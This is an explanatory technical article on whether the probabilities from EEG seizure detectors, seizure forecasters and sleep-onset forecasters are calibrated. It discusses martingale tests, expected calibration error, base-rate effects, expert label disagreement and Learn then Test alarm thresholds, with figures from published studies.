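For a patient who starts at 5%, the expected movement is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If one patient's forecast swings from 5% to 35% and back five times, each of the ten jumps contributes 0.09, for a total of 0.9, about 19 times the expected amount. Movement is never negative, so a quantity that averages 0.0475 can reach 0.9 at most 5.3% of the time. One such path is therefore suspicious, and a second would be close to conclusive evidence of miscalibration.

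With many patients, the practical test is to subtract the fall in uncertainty from the movement at every step, average the differences, and check whether that average differs from zero. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. Fifty patients who start at 5% should produce a total of 50 × 0.0475 ≈ 2.4, so the invented ward is slightly too small despite its millions of readings, and would need 64 patients.

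In their own applications, they found both too much movement and too little. Volunteers who forecast geopolitical events moved their probabilities 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, while a baseball algorithm's probabilities moved slightly too little. Foster and Stine found excess movement in basketball models, most of all in a crude one that treats a five-point lead in the first quarter like the same lead with ten seconds left. They also built a filter that brought the average movement on new games to about the right level and slightly lowered the squared error, although it sometimes gave probabilities outside the range from 0 to 1.

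Random jitter can make the test unreliable when the monitor gives one reading a second. If each forecast carries independent noise with variance s², the expected excess movement is 2s² per step. Noise with a standard deviation of half a percentage point is too small for a nurse to notice, but over 72,000 steps it adds 3.6 to the movement, about 76 times what the patient's real changes should produce. Using one forecast every half hour cuts the added movement to 0.002. The test still works with fewer forecasts because a martingale sampled at fewer moments is still a martingale.

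Smoothing, which developers may add to stop a display flickering, causes the opposite error. Suppose each update moves the display halfway from its last value to the best current estimate. If new evidence raises the estimate from 5% to 45%, the display shows 25%, then 35%, then 40%, and anyone watching can predict that it will keep rising. Its total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, is a third of what a single jump to 45% would have produced. Wilkinson and Ferro use a forecaster who smooths in this way as an example of a sequence that fails their definition. Their test draws an artificial outcome from the next forecast in the sequence. For a yes-or-no event, this means tossing a coin weighted by the next forecast and checking the current forecast against the toss. If the sequence is calibrated, the current forecasts match the tosses as they would match real outcomes.

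None of these tests can detect every fault. Augenblick and Rabin point out that their test never finds an error in a step that starts from exactly 50%, and that it passes someone who updates correctly on evidence about the wrong thing. Adding the real outcome as the last point on each path helps. If a program is stuck at 5% when the true rate is 15%, its probabilities don't move until the outcome is added, and the squared final jumps then average 0.14, nearly three times the expected 0.0475. These tests only check updating within one patient's recording, so a model that goes wrong over months, as patients and practice change, needs different tests.

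### When the question moves with the clock

The seizure monitor has a present-state target, so its readings should not form a martingale. In the middle of a seizure, a correct reading is close to 100%, but it will predictably fall close to zero within a few minutes because seizures end. The expected next value is therefore lower than the current one, even though the monitor is working correctly. Foster and Stine point out more generally that a stationary series, one that keeps returning to its average, is not a martingale, although successive forecasts of its value at one fixed date are.

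A horizon target fails for a related reason. At 1 p.m. the monitor forecasts whether a seizure will begin by 2 p.m., and at 1:30 it forecasts whether one will begin by 2:30. These are different events, so the 1 p.m. forecast need not equal the average of the possible 1:30 forecasts. The limit on climbing fails too. Suppose a monitor forecasts the next hour, once an hour. It reads 50% in a tenth of hours, chosen at random, and zero in the others, and each reading is the correct probability. The average reading is 5%. Over 20 hours, the chance that a given patient's reading reaches 50% at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The monitor is still perfectly calibrated, so applying the 10% limit would wrongly reject it.

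Wilkinson and Ferro contrast forecasts of one fixed event with rolling-event sequences, in which each forecast has its own outcome and the forecaster learns that outcome before making the next forecast. The standard tests for rolling-event sequences do not suit a monitor that forecasts the next hour every second, because consecutive windows overlap except for one second at each end, and the first outcome is usually unknown when the second forecast is made. Taking one reading an hour avoids both problems but uses only one reading in 3,600. Most of what it discards is repetition.

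People also look at a monitor's trend, and calibrated forecasts may give little information about it. *Parity Calibration* (Chung, Rumack and Gupta) gives the example of a quantity that is negative at every odd step and positive at every even one. A forecaster who always predicts the same symmetric spread around zero is calibrated by the usual definitions. But when the quantity is positive, this forecaster gives at least a 50% chance that the next value will be lower, although it always is. When the quantity is negative, the forecaster gives less than a 50% chance of a fall, although the quantity always rises.

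## Seizure detectors that score brain recordings second by second

An EEG machine measures voltage differences between pairs of electrodes on the scalp, usually about twenty pairs, called channels. A seizure appears as rhythmic activity that builds, spreads and stops, but a loose electrode or a nurse patting a baby can produce a similar pattern. Telling them apart takes training, and few hospitals have an expert at the screen all night. Seizure detectors are meant to watch the recording when no expert can. They estimate the probability that a seizure is happening now, and update it every few seconds or faster.

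### From voltages to a trend on a screen

The network that Borovac and colleagues use is small enough to describe in full. It takes 16 seconds of EEG, filtered and reduced to 62 samples a second. Eleven layers of short filters slide along each channel and turn it into a list of features, and an attention layer merges the channels, giving more weight to some than to others. A final layer produces two scores, z₀ for "no seizure" and z₁ for "seizure", and the seizure probability is

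p = e^(z₁) / (e^(z₀) + e^(z₁)).

Developers overlap segments to get a continuous trace. Sverrisson and Guðmundsson's *LookAroundNet* (2026) also classifies 16-second segments, but it moves the window forward two seconds at a time and averages the overlapping outputs. In training, a segment is labeled as seizure if seizure fills more than half of it, so the output is, strictly, the probability that most of the 16 seconds are seizure. Seizures shorter than eight seconds, which make up about 15% of those in one of the test sets, never get the label.

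Other networks score every time step instead of labeling whole segments. In *SeizureTransformer* (2025), Wu, Zhao and Yener feed in a minute of EEG at 256 samples a second and get back 15,360 probabilities, one per sample. The network processes the whole minute at once, so the probabilities for the tenth second depend partly on the fifty seconds after it. LookAroundNet, in its standard form, reads 32 seconds past the segment it is scoring. Both methods work for reviewing a finished recording. A bedside monitor would have to either delay each probability or compute it without the later data, and a calibration check on finished recordings would not apply to probabilities computed without that data.

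Persyst's EEG software shows seizure probability as a trend. According to the company's *Seizure Detection and Seizure Probability provide complementary information*, the trend has a value between 0.0 and 1.0 for every second, and a separate mark appears when the EEG passes a threshold the user has set. In the version for newborns, the software can revise a value for several minutes as more EEG comes in, so a doctor who scrolls back through the trend may see different values from those the nurse saw at the time.

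Duckworth, Motan and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of the Persyst Automated Seizure Detector in the Neonatal Population*, tested that version on 98 newborns in intensive care, 49 with seizures and 49 without. They took one hour of EEG from each and recorded the highest probability the software gave. At a cut-off of 0.6, it caught 80% of the newborns with seizures and wrongly flagged 2% of the others. Above 0.8 it caught 65% and flagged none of the others, which they read as a strong sign that doctors should start medication at such readings. (Their conclusion is more cautious, and recommends the software for now as a prompt for expert review.)

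These are measures of discrimination, and they don't show whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of seizure. Half the newborns in the test had seizures, compared with about 19% of those eligible for it. With the same error rates and a 19% prevalence, 90% of newborns who reached 0.6 would have seizures, down from 98% in the test. There were no false flags at 0.8 among 49 newborns, but the true rate could still be as high as 6%, and at that rate only 72% of newborns above 0.8 would have seizures. Newborns at risk are also monitored for at least a day. If 2% of seizure-free hours reach 0.6 and the hours are independent, 38% of seizure-free newborns would reach it within 24 hours.

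Two other numbers are easy to confuse with a calibrated probability. The first is the seizure burden that Clarity, the software that comes with Ceribell's EEG headband, displays as a percentage. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* (Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is the share of the last five minutes that the algorithm counts as seizure, so a burden of 50% does not mean a 50% chance of seizure. The second is a cut-off tuned to one patient, which some papers call "calibrated". *Multimodal Pretraining for Generalizable EEG Representation Learning* (2026) plots a smoothed seizure probability over two hours with a "calibrated" threshold of 0.39, the value that best separated that patient's seizure windows from the rest.

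### Measuring calibration in newborns and adults

In 2022, Borovac, Runarsson and colleagues, in *Calibration of Automatic Seizure Detection Algorithms*, checked how well calibrated the probabilities from neural-network seizure detectors were, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. They trained one detector on recordings from 79 newborns, leaving out each newborn in turn for testing. They trained another on recordings from 297 adults at Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia and tested it on 41 others. Seizure segments made up 10% of the newborn data and 12% of the adult data, but every training batch held 64 seizure and 64 non-seizure segments.

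About 93% of the newborn detector's outputs and 83% of the adult detector's were close to 0 or 1. On one 56-minute newborn recording, the detector gave high probabilities of seizure for long stretches where no expert had marked one.

Their remedy was Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network at each training step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. It normally stops when training ends, but in the Monte Carlo version it continues, so the same segment gives a slightly different answer each time. The detector reports the average of ten answers, which moves toward 50% when they disagree.

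The ECE fell from 4.9% to 1.11% in newborns and from 3.96% to 2.08% in adults, while the AUROC barely changed (0.90 to 0.93 in newborns and 0.90 to 0.89 in adults). However, the comparison detector was trained without dropout, so part of the gain may come from better training rather than from the averaging.

In 2024, Borovac and colleagues compared dropout with temperature scaling, an ensemble, and mixup. The ensemble averages the outputs of ten copies of the detector, which are trained on the same data but start from different random weights. Mixup trains the detector on blends of two randomly chosen segments. A blend of 70% seizure segment and 30% non-seizure segment is labeled 0.7, so training pushes the network's outputs less strongly toward 0 or 1.

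They reported three calibration measures. The first was the common, confidence-based ECE, in five bins from 0.5 to 1. The overconfidence error counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and weights them by confidence:

OE = Σ (n_k / n) × conf_k × max(conf_k − acc_k, 0).

The static calibration error is the average of separate ECEs for the true seizure and true non-seizure segments. (The published formula also divides by the number of bins, but the published values make sense only without that step.)

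| Detector | ECE | Overconfidence error | Static calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, no correction | 1.61% | 1.55% | 3.54% |
| Adults, temperature scaling | 2.58% | 0.0% | 3.21% |
| Adults, ensemble | 0.62% | 0.03% | 2.02% |
| Adults, dropout | 1.58% | 0.0% | 2.31% |
| Adults, mixup | 4.05% | 0.0% | 3.65% |
| Newborns, no correction | 8.76% | 8.76% | 9.01% |
| Newborns, ensemble | 4.72% | 4.72% | 5.40% |
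| Newborns, dropout | 4.80% | 4.80% | 5.27% |
| Newborns, mixup | 1.76% | 1.51% | 7.62% |

The ensemble had the lowest Brier score and log loss in both groups, and cut the newborn log loss from 0.59 to 0.29. It takes ten times as much computation.

Temperature scaling removed the adult detector's overconfidence but worsened its ECE. This is probably because training on balanced batches made the predicted probabilities too high across the whole range. Raising the temperature then pushed the low probabilities, which make up most of the data, even higher. The Brier score and log loss did not change. Temperature scaling was not tested on the newborn dataset because it had no spare validation set for fitting the temperature.

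Dropout improved calibration in adults much less than it had two years earlier, lowering the ECE only from 1.61% to 1.58%. In newborns it still nearly halved the ECE. Borovac and colleagues suggest that there was less miscalibration to correct in the new adult detector, which became more accurate after they stopped normalising the EEG and doubled the batch size. When a detector is nearly certain about every segment, its ECE is close to its error rate. For example, a detector that is 99% sure of every segment and correct on 95% of them has an ECE of 4%.

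The newborn error rose from 4.9% to 8.76% because the test data changed. All newborn segments overlapped by 12 seconds in 2022, but only the seizure segments did in 2024. The 2024 test therefore counted most seizure seconds about four times, and seizure made up 49% of its newborn segments. The detector makes more mistakes on seizure segments, so having more of them in the test raises the average error.

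It is unclear how reliable the smaller differences are. The adult results come from 41 people, 31 of whom had seizures, and in both groups about three patients were hard for every detector. The calibration figures have no confidence intervals, and resampling by patient would probably give wide ones.

### What confidence from 0.5 to 1 leaves out

A doctor looking at a seizure trend wants to know how often a seizure is occurring when the detector reads 95%. Confidence-based ECE can hide this completely because it pools readings of 95% with readings of 5%. This is a serious problem for detectors trained on balanced batches.

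A hypothetical detector outputs only two seizure probabilities, 95% and 5%. It outputs 95% for 95% of seizure segments and 5% of non-seizure segments, and it outputs 5% for all other segments. On a test set where half the segments contain seizure, it is perfectly calibrated. But if only 100 of 1,000 segments contain seizure, it outputs 95% for 95 seizure segments and 45 non-seizure segments, so only 68% of the segments given that probability contain seizure. It outputs 5% for the remaining 860 segments, of which only five, or 0.6%, contain seizure.

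The detector's confidence is 95% throughout, and it is right about 950 segments out of 1,000, so its ECE and overconfidence error are both zero. If only 1% of segments contained seizure activity, 16% of those given a 95% probability of seizure would contain it, but the ECE would still be zero. Whenever a detector's error rate is the same in both classes, the ECE doesn't change with the base rate.

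Borovac and colleagues concluded in 2022 that a low overconfidence error would let users trust predictions with confidence above 0.9. This is true of those predictions as a group, but most of them are "no seizure" predictions, and it need not hold for the "seizure" ones. Their newborn detector with dropout caught 78% of seizure segments and flagged 5% of the others, averaged over patients who had seizures. If 10% of segments contained seizures, roughly a third of the segments it flagged would be false alarms. The false alarms may have had lower seizure probabilities, but only a plot of the seizure probability from 0 to 1 would show whether they did.

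The static calibration error is designed to keep the common class from dominating the score. But it groups segments by their true answer, which, as the previous section explained, makes a calibrated monitor look miscalibrated. Suppose a detector gives a 90% chance of seizure to 100 segments, 90 of which are seizures, and a 10% chance to 1,000 segments, 100 of which are seizures. This detector is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence in its answer is always 90%. But it gets only 90 of the 190 seizure segments right, a gap of 43 points, and 900 of the 910 others, a gap of 9 points. The static calibration error is the average of these gaps, 26%. The error is zero for the two-value detector above, even though its 95% is right only 68% of the time.

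This affects how to read the mixup result for newborns. The ECE of 1.76% hid opposite errors, since Borovac and colleagues found the detector overconfident on seizure segments and underconfident on the others. The published sensitivity (69%) and specificity (97%) allow a rough estimate of how often each kind of call was right. With 49% of segments in seizure, about 96% of the detector's seizure calls would be right, but only 76% of its "no seizure" calls, and its average confidence must have been around 85%. If confidence was similar for both kinds of call, the seizure probability was too low at both ends of the scale. The detector would then be understating the danger to a nurse, although "overconfident on seizure" suggests the opposite.

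### Test sets with more seizure than a ward

In the 2024 test sets, seizure made up 17% of adult segments and 49% of newborn segments, but it filled only 6.3% of recording time in the adult test set and 9.75% in the newborn collection. After a base-rate correction, a 90% reading that is perfectly calibrated on the adult test segments would be right about 75% of the time over the whole recordings. The equivalent newborn reading would be right half the time. On home recordings where seizure fills 0.33% of the time, the adult reading would be right about one time in eight. The correction assumes that seizures and background look the same everywhere, which is optimistic for a patient walking around at home.

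LookAroundNet allows a rough check of calibration on real recordings. Sverrisson and Guðmundsson trained it on a sample in which seizure was far more common than it is in practice. A cut-off of 0.5 gave too many false positives, so they raised it to 0.85. If the probabilities were calibrated, at least 85% of the seconds the detector marked should have been seizure.

| Test recordings | Time in seizure | Marked seconds in seizure, one detector | Marked seconds in seizure, ensemble |
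|---|---|---|---|
| Temple University Hospital | 5.93% | 77.4% | 91.6% |
| Siena, patients mostly in bed | 0.56% | 59.4% | 74.5% |
| Patients at home (Kvikna) | 0.33% | 18.9% | 40.2% |
| Leuven, assessment before surgery | 0.08% | 33.0% | 71.0% |

Scores of 0.85 or more were right about three times in four at one hospital but less than one time in five in people's homes. These are only approximate pooled frequencies, because they are averaged over several training runs and depend on the scoring rules. Differences in how common seizures were can't be the whole explanation, since seizures were rarest in Leuven but results were worst in the home recordings. Many of the false positives came from a few home recordings with loose electrodes, and some others were real seizures that the annotators had missed.

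The ensemble averages the probabilities of three detectors that use different stretches of surrounding EEG. With the same cut-off, its readings above 0.85 were right more often in all four places, which fits Borovac and colleagues' results with ensembles.

### Which newer detectors report calibration

Most papers on these detectors don't report calibration. Sverrisson and Guðmundsson's main results are sensitivity, precision, F1 (which combines the two) and false positives per day, although Guðmundsson had worked on both of the Borovac studies. Wu and colleagues report AUROC and similar figures. SeizureTransformer won a 2025 competition on 4,360 hours of recordings from 65 patients at a Danish epilepsy centre, using a cut-off of 0.8. It found 37% of the seizures with one false alarm a day, and 45% of its alarms were right. Its readings are for time steps rather than whole alarms, so the 45%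 doesn't prove that they were too high. But someone who took 0.8 to mean that an alarm had an 80% chance of being a real seizure would have been misled, because fewer than half were.

Kontras, Osselaer and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAtlas*, tested 23 pretrained and comparison models on seven collections of seizure recordings, totaling about 58,000 hours. They object to AUROC on short windows because it can stay high while a model produces an unacceptable number of false alarms. They prefer to measure the share of seizures caught at given false-alarm rates. This is a better guide to clinical use, but like AUROC it depends only on how the model ranks moments, so it doesn't measure calibration. When they fitted the final layer without any labels from the hospital under test, every model lost between a quarter and nearly half of its performance. Calibration seldom holds up any better when a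 model is moved to a new hospital.

The exception is Seoni, Molinari and colleagues (2026), in *An integrated calibration–uncertainty framework for improving the reliability of deep learning models*. Their network combines convolutional layers with a recurrent part that processes each four-second segment in both directions, and they trained it on 13 children from a Boston collection. They tried Monte Carlo dropout at seven rates, and the ECE was lowest, at 0.042, with 30% of units dropped. They also wanted wrong answers to have higher uncertainty than right ones, which worked best at 1%. Weighing the two goals, they chose 10%, where the ECE was 0.061.

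Those ECE figures come from 318 segments from two children, half of them recorded during seizures. Even if the segments were independent, the standard error of the accuracy would be about 1.5 percentage points, so the difference between 0.042 and 0.061 may be noise. Seoni and colleagues also left out non-seizure segments within 30 seconds of a seizure, where the EEG is hardest to judge, and did not keep the segments in order. They acknowledge that the test therefore differs from real-time monitoring.

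The detector then passed its most uncertain segments to a clinician. Its accuracy was 91.7% on all 314 test segments from two more children and 99.6% on the 74% it kept. It misclassified one of the non-seizure segments it kept, or about 1% of them. If 1% of the segments on a ward contained seizure, that error rate would produce about as many false seizure calls as true ones, and the clinician would still have to review about six hours of every 24.

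Handing uncertain segments to a human reader doesn't require calibrated probabilities. In *Classification with a Deferral Option and Low-Trust Filtering for Automated Seizure Detection* (2021), Becker, Vandecasteele and colleagues used this approach on 220 days of EEG from behind-the-ear electrodes, with 114 seizures. If the reader makes no mistakes, handing over the least certain 10% of the data catches about 90% of the seizures, and handing over 40% catches about 99%. Temperature scaling gave the same results as the raw scores, because the choice of what to hand over depends on which segments rank as least certain.

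*Neonatal EEG Seizure Prediction with Quantum Inspired Continuous-Variable (Bosonic) Reservoir Computing* (2026) and *CLSP-REQA* (2026) also report ECE, but for forecasts of seizures that have not begun.

### When the experts disagree

Every figure so far was calculated by taking the expert's label as the truth. *Clinical translation of machine learning algorithms for seizure detection in scalp electroencephalography* (2024) describes a 2009 experiment in which nine clinicians judged whether ten-second pieces of EEG from intensive care showed a seizure. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.5 among the experienced clinicians and 0.29 among the others.

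Alsherbini and colleagues, some of whom work for Ceribell, show that the measured base rate of a condition can depend on who reads the recordings. Five to seven specialists independently judged whether each of 604 recordings met the criteria for electrographic status epilepticus, meaning ten minutes of continuous seizure or seizure for at least a fifth of any hour. A majority of the whole group judged that 8 recordings did. Studies commonly use the majority judgment of three readers, and depending on which three were chosen, the number of cases ranged from 4 to 18.

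If a monitor's probabilities added up to ten expected cases, it would be overestimating by a factor of 2.5 judged against one panel's labels, and underestimating by nearly half judged against another's. Much of the readers' agreement was on recordings that clearly were not status epilepticus. At least 80% of the readers agreed on 582 of the 604 recordings, but only two of those were positive.

The usual response is to use clean labels. In 2022 Borovac and colleagues kept only newborn segments on which all three experts agreed. This makes the labels more reliable and also changes what the probability means. Suppose that for a certain kind of segment, each expert independently has a 70% chance of calling it a seizure. How often the label says "seizure" then depends on the rule:

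| Labelling rule | Label is "seizure" |
|---|---|
| One expert | 70% |
| Majority of three | 78% |
| Majority of seven | 87% |
| Three experts, keeping only unanimous segments | 93% |

In the last row, 0.7³ = 34.3% of the segments get three votes for seizure and 0.3³ = 2.7% get three against. The other 63% are dropped, so 34.3/37 = 93% of the remaining segments are labeled as seizures. A detector that learned from these labels and was perfectly calibrated on them would give a probability of 93% for segments that three in ten experts would not call seizures. Real experts are less independent than this, since some are consistently stricter than others, but the labels would still push the probability in the same direction.

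At an even split, all four rules give 50%. But the unanimous rule discards three quarters of those segments, so a test set built with it contains few of the cases where a reading of 50% would be most appropriate.

A detector can give a 50% probability of seizure for two reasons. It may be unable to classify segments that an expert could classify at once, for example because of a bad electrode. Half of those segments are clear seizures and half are clearly not. Or the EEG itself may be ambiguous, so that experts would split on every segment. *Monitoring the Burden of Seizures and Highly Epileptiform Patterns in Critical Care* (2020) describes patterns that lie on a continuum with seizures, are sometimes hard to distinguish from them, and may also benefit from anti-seizure drugs. Both kinds of 50% can be perfectly calibrated against majority labels. In the first case, the nurse should call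 an expert. In the second, another opinion would not settle the question, and the doctor has to decide whether to treat an ambiguous pattern.

*BUNDL* (Shama and Venkataraman, 2024) trains a seizure detector on a mixture of the clinician's yes-or-no mark and the network's own average prediction, giving the network's prediction more weight where it is more uncertain. If the clinician marked a seizure, the network's average is 50% and its uncertainty is 0.4, the training target is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The method treats marked seizures as less reliable than unmarked stretches, because clinicians tend to mark too much to avoid missing anything. The tests measured how well the networks find seizures and locate where in the brain they begin, so it is an open question whether a trained network's prediction of 80% would match the share of experts who see a seizure.

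A simple way to check that would be to have several experts label each segment and compare the detector's reading with the share who said "seizure". Nobody seems to have run this test on a seizure detector yet. Alsherbini and colleagues came closest, counting votes for every recording, but they compared them with the algorithm's yes-or-no output. The 2024 review describes collections large enough for the full test, including one in which 20 neurophysiologists labelled 71,982 ten-second segments.

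## Warnings issued before a seizure or sleep begins

Experts can check a seizure detector by reading the same EEG, though they sometimes disagree. They can't check a seizure forecast this way because no agreed EEG pattern shows that a seizure is coming. Researchers have to wait for a seizure, then label everything recorded in a chosen period before its onset, called the preictal period, as positive, whatever the EEG looks like.

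Researchers choose the horizon, which is the period before a seizure in which a warning counts as correct. *Calibrating Deep Learning Classifiers for Patient-Independent Electroencephalogram Seizure Forecasting* (2024) notes that studies use horizons of 10 to 90 minutes, and uses 15. A longer horizon raises the base rate and counts more early warnings as correct. For example, a warning 20 minutes before a seizure is a false alarm with a 15-minute horizon but correct with a 60-minute one.

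Seizures are also rare, and all the positive readings before a seizure depend on that one event, so a test with nine seizures is small no matter how many readings it contains.

*SeFEF* (2025), a framework for evaluating seizure forecasts, computes reliability and resolution, and compares the Brier score with that of a reference:

Brier skill score = 1 − Brier / Brier of the reference.

A suitable reference is a constant forecast based on the patient's past seizure rate. For one seizure a day and a 60-minute horizon, this forecast has a Brier score of 0.040. A model that scores 0.038 therefore has a skill of only about 5%, even though its score is close to zero, the best possible.

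### True probabilities and promised alarm rates

A developer can aim to calibrate the forecast, so that patients can decide for themselves what to do at a risk of 5% or 40%. Alternatively, the developer can hide the number, sound an alarm above some threshold, and promise to keep false alarms below a stated rate. Keeping that promise doesn't require calibration, because the developer can raise the threshold if the scores are too high.

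But patients can't tell from a limit on false alarms how likely a seizure is when the alarm sounds. Suppose two patients wear a device that catches every seizure and gives one false alarm a week. Seven in eight alarms are correct for the patient who has a seizure every day, but only one in eleven is correct for the patient who has one every ten weeks.

### How Learn then Test works

In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) turn such a promise into a series of statistical tests. They call this calibrating the model, but the method sets a threshold and doesn't change the probabilities.

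1. Take a trained model and list some candidate settings, such as alarm thresholds of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.
2. Choose α, the highest acceptable risk, and δ, the acceptable chance that the promise turns out to be false.
3. For each candidate, suppose that its true risk is above α.
4. From held-out data, compute a p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this good if the true risk were exactly α.
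5. Keep the candidates with small enough p-values, allowing for the number of tests.
6. Use any candidate that survives, for example the one that catches the most seizures. If none survives, the procedure returns nothing.

If λ̂ is the chosen setting and R(λ̂) its true risk, the result is

P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

Suppose we want false alarms on at most 10% of seizure-free nights (α = 0.1) and accept a 10% chance of being wrong (δ = 0.1). We have 50 independent held-out nights. If k of them contain a false alarm, the p-value is the chance that a binomial variable with 50 trials and success probability 0.1 is at most k.

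| Threshold | Nights with a false alarm | p-value | Bonferroni | Fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 of 50 | 0.005 | passes | passes |
| 0.8 | 1 of 50 | 0.034 | fails | passes |
| 0.7 | 2 of 50 | 0.112 | fails | fails |
| 0.6 | 5 of 50 | 0.616 | fails | not tested |

The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates, so each p-value must be below 0.025. Fixed sequence testing starts at the strictest threshold, compares each p-value with the full δ of 0.1, and stops at the first failure. It needs no correction because a mistake can happen only if the first unsafe threshold in the sequence passes, which has a probability of at most δ. The order must be fixed before anyone looks at the held-out data.

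The 0.7 threshold fails the test, although it gave false alarms on only 2 of 50 nights (4%). If the true rate were 10% of nights, there would be an 11% chance of seeing two or fewer such nights in 50, and passing requires a chance below 10%. Even a threshold with no false alarms needs at least 22 nights to pass, because the chance of that result at a true rate of 10% first drops below 10% at 22 nights (0.9²² ≈ 0.098).

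Testing more candidate policies can also make it harder to certify any of them. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) used risk control to decide which intensive-care alarms to silence, and found that a grid fine enough to contain a good policy could be too fine for any policy to be certified. Choosing the grid on separate data raised the number of data splits that produced a certified policy from 1 of 15 to 8 of 15. With the risk limit at 5%, the system silenced 1.5% of genuine alarms.

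The guarantee covers only the risk that the developer chose to limit. If that risk is false alarms, the guarantee puts no limit on missed seizures. It also holds only on average over the population that supplied the held-out data, and individual patients can be far from that average. In *Enhancing seizure prediction using a DC-SA-EBiLSTM framework with self-attention mechanism*, a seizure predictor gave some patients no false alarms and another patient 0.91 an hour.

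### Seizure alarms with a limit on false alarms

*Utilizing risk-controlling prediction calibration to reduce false alarm rates* (Segal, Keidar and colleagues, 2023) uses Learn then Test to choose the alarm threshold λ for a neural network that predicts seizures from scalp EEG up to an hour ahead. The network classifies a new stretch of EEG every three seconds. A second step raises an alarm when more than a fraction λ of the recent classifications are positive, and merges the results into one output a minute.

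Segal and colleagues first tested on independently generated simulated sequences, where the average false alarm rate stayed below every limit they set. They then tested on seven recordings from six patients, about 20 hours in all, taken from a public collection of 34 recordings from 15 patients. False alarms fell from 5.60 to 0.45 an hour, a drop of 92%, but the adjusted system missed four of the nine seizures, all of which the original network had warned of.

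Catching all nine seizures is weak evidence for the original system, because it gave 5.6 alarms an hour, and random alarms at that rate would miss only about one preictal hour in 250. Segal and colleagues noticed that in the recordings that lost the most sensitivity, the original alarms were spread evenly between the preictal period and the rest, so the adjustment had exposed a weak model. The adjusted system caught five of the nine seizures at 0.45 alarms an hour. Random alarms at that rate would catch about three, and would catch five or more about one time in five. The results were better in three recordings, where the system warned of the seizure and gave no false alarms, but two of those lasted only about two hours, so the preictal hour was nearly half of each.

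Even at the lower rate, the system raises eleven false alarms a day. If a patient has one seizure a week and the system catches five in nine seizures, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. Segal and colleagues call their results far from clinically relevant.

The guarantee also requires the held-out data to be independent draws from the same population as future data, and the real data did not meet this requirement. Segal and colleagues could not split the recordings at random because they needed test patients with at least three recordings, two of them with seizures. Only five recordings were left for choosing λ. Readings within a recording are not independent. If each recording counted once, as right or wrong, five perfect recordings could certify a limit no stricter than 37% with δ at 10%.

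Segal and colleagues also calculated their p-values with a normal approximation, which they found inaccurate for so few recordings. No λ could meet a strict limit. False alarms stayed under the chosen limit for all six test patients, but that is too few patients to establish that this would continue. *EEG-Based Seizure Prediction Approaches Within Clinically Relevant Pre-seizure Windows*, a systematic review, rates the study's risk of bias as unclear, partly because details about the split are missing. The method missed four of nine seizures, which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 14% to 79%. Narrowing that range to about ten points either way would take roughly a hundred independent seizures.

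False alarm rates are hard to compare across studies because each counts false alarms differently. Segal and colleagues count an alarm 61 minutes before a seizure as false. *CG-MambaNet* (2026), another seizure predictor, excludes the four hours on either side of each seizure when calculating its false alarm rate. It also counts an alarm only after the score has stayed above the threshold for 30 seconds, and doesn't count another until the score has stayed below it for a minute.

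### Sleep onset: good ranking with wrong probabilities

Sleep begins every night, so forecasters have more sleep onsets than seizures to learn from. *Where Does EEG Sleep-Onset Forecasting Skill Arise?* (Amini, Alijanpour and colleagues, 2026) tests models that use the last 30 seconds of EEG to forecast whether N2, a stage of sleep, will begin within five minutes. A transitional stage, N1, usually comes between waking and N2. Human scorers label the stages afterwards, in 30-second segments.

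Amini and colleagues tested a logistic regression that used ten simple EEG features and a convolutional network that took the raw signal as input. They tested them on 15 new people from the study that supplied the training data, and on 17 people from a different study in the same collection, who were recorded in hospital on nights when they took a placebo or a sleeping drug.

| Model and test set | AUROC within a night | Average forecast minus event rate | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
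|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, same study | 0.80 | −0.033 | 0.125 | 0.153 |
| Logistic regression, external study | 0.82 | −0.130 | 0.154 | 0.160 |
| Network, same study | 0.88 | +0.020 | 0.095 | 0.153 |
| Network, external study | 0.79 | +0.006 | 0.121 | 0.160 |

In the external study, the logistic regression ranked moments as well as before, but its probabilities were 13 percentage points too low on average. N2 began within five minutes after 19.5% of the forecasts, but the average forecast was about 6.5%. The event rate had been almost the same in the first test, at 18.5%, so a base-rate correction would not have predicted the error. Selecting a model by AUROC on the external study would have favored the logistic regression, although the network had better probabilities and a much lower Brier score.

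AUROC within a night is also an easy test. The positive moments are always the last ones before N2, so a clock counting up from lights-off would score a perfect 1. Amini and colleagues therefore also compared different people at similar times after lights-off. The logistic regression still scored 0.80 on the external study, so it had learned something from the EEG.

Much of what the model learned may have been how to recognise N1. N2 followed within five minutes of 7–8% of forecasts made while the person was awake and 43–59% of those made during N1. In the same-study test, 99% of the logistic regression's improvement over a constant forecast came from moments in N1. A reference forecast based only on the scored stage, 7% for waking and 48% for N1, beat the logistic regression on both test sets. No model consistently beat this reference while people were still awake. A model can therefore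 score well at forecasting an event within five minutes largely by detecting a state that is already present, which gives less warning than the five-minute horizon suggests.

The alarm results come from a separate experiment on the development data, in which models forecast the start of N1 from waking EEG. The best model's probabilities were 5 points too high on average, and recalibration reduced this average error to zero. At a fixed threshold, recalibration also cut false alarms from 3.85 to 0.71 an hour, but the share of sleep onsets with a warning fell from 59% to 24%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious a missed onset is. Lowering the threshold would restore some of the warnings but also some of the false alarms. Most of these figures have wide uncertainty intervals because each test set included so few people.

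### Adapting to the patient and to a poor signal

*Calibrating Deep Learning Classifiers for Patient-Independent Electroencephalogram Seizure Forecasting* uses "calibration" in another sense, to mean taking a network trained on other patients and training it further on one or two seizures from the new patient. In tests on eight patients from each of two collections, accuracy rose by 12 points with one seizure and 16 with two in the first collection, and by 15 and 23 in the second. The paper acknowledges that the method can't help people who have not yet had a recorded seizure.

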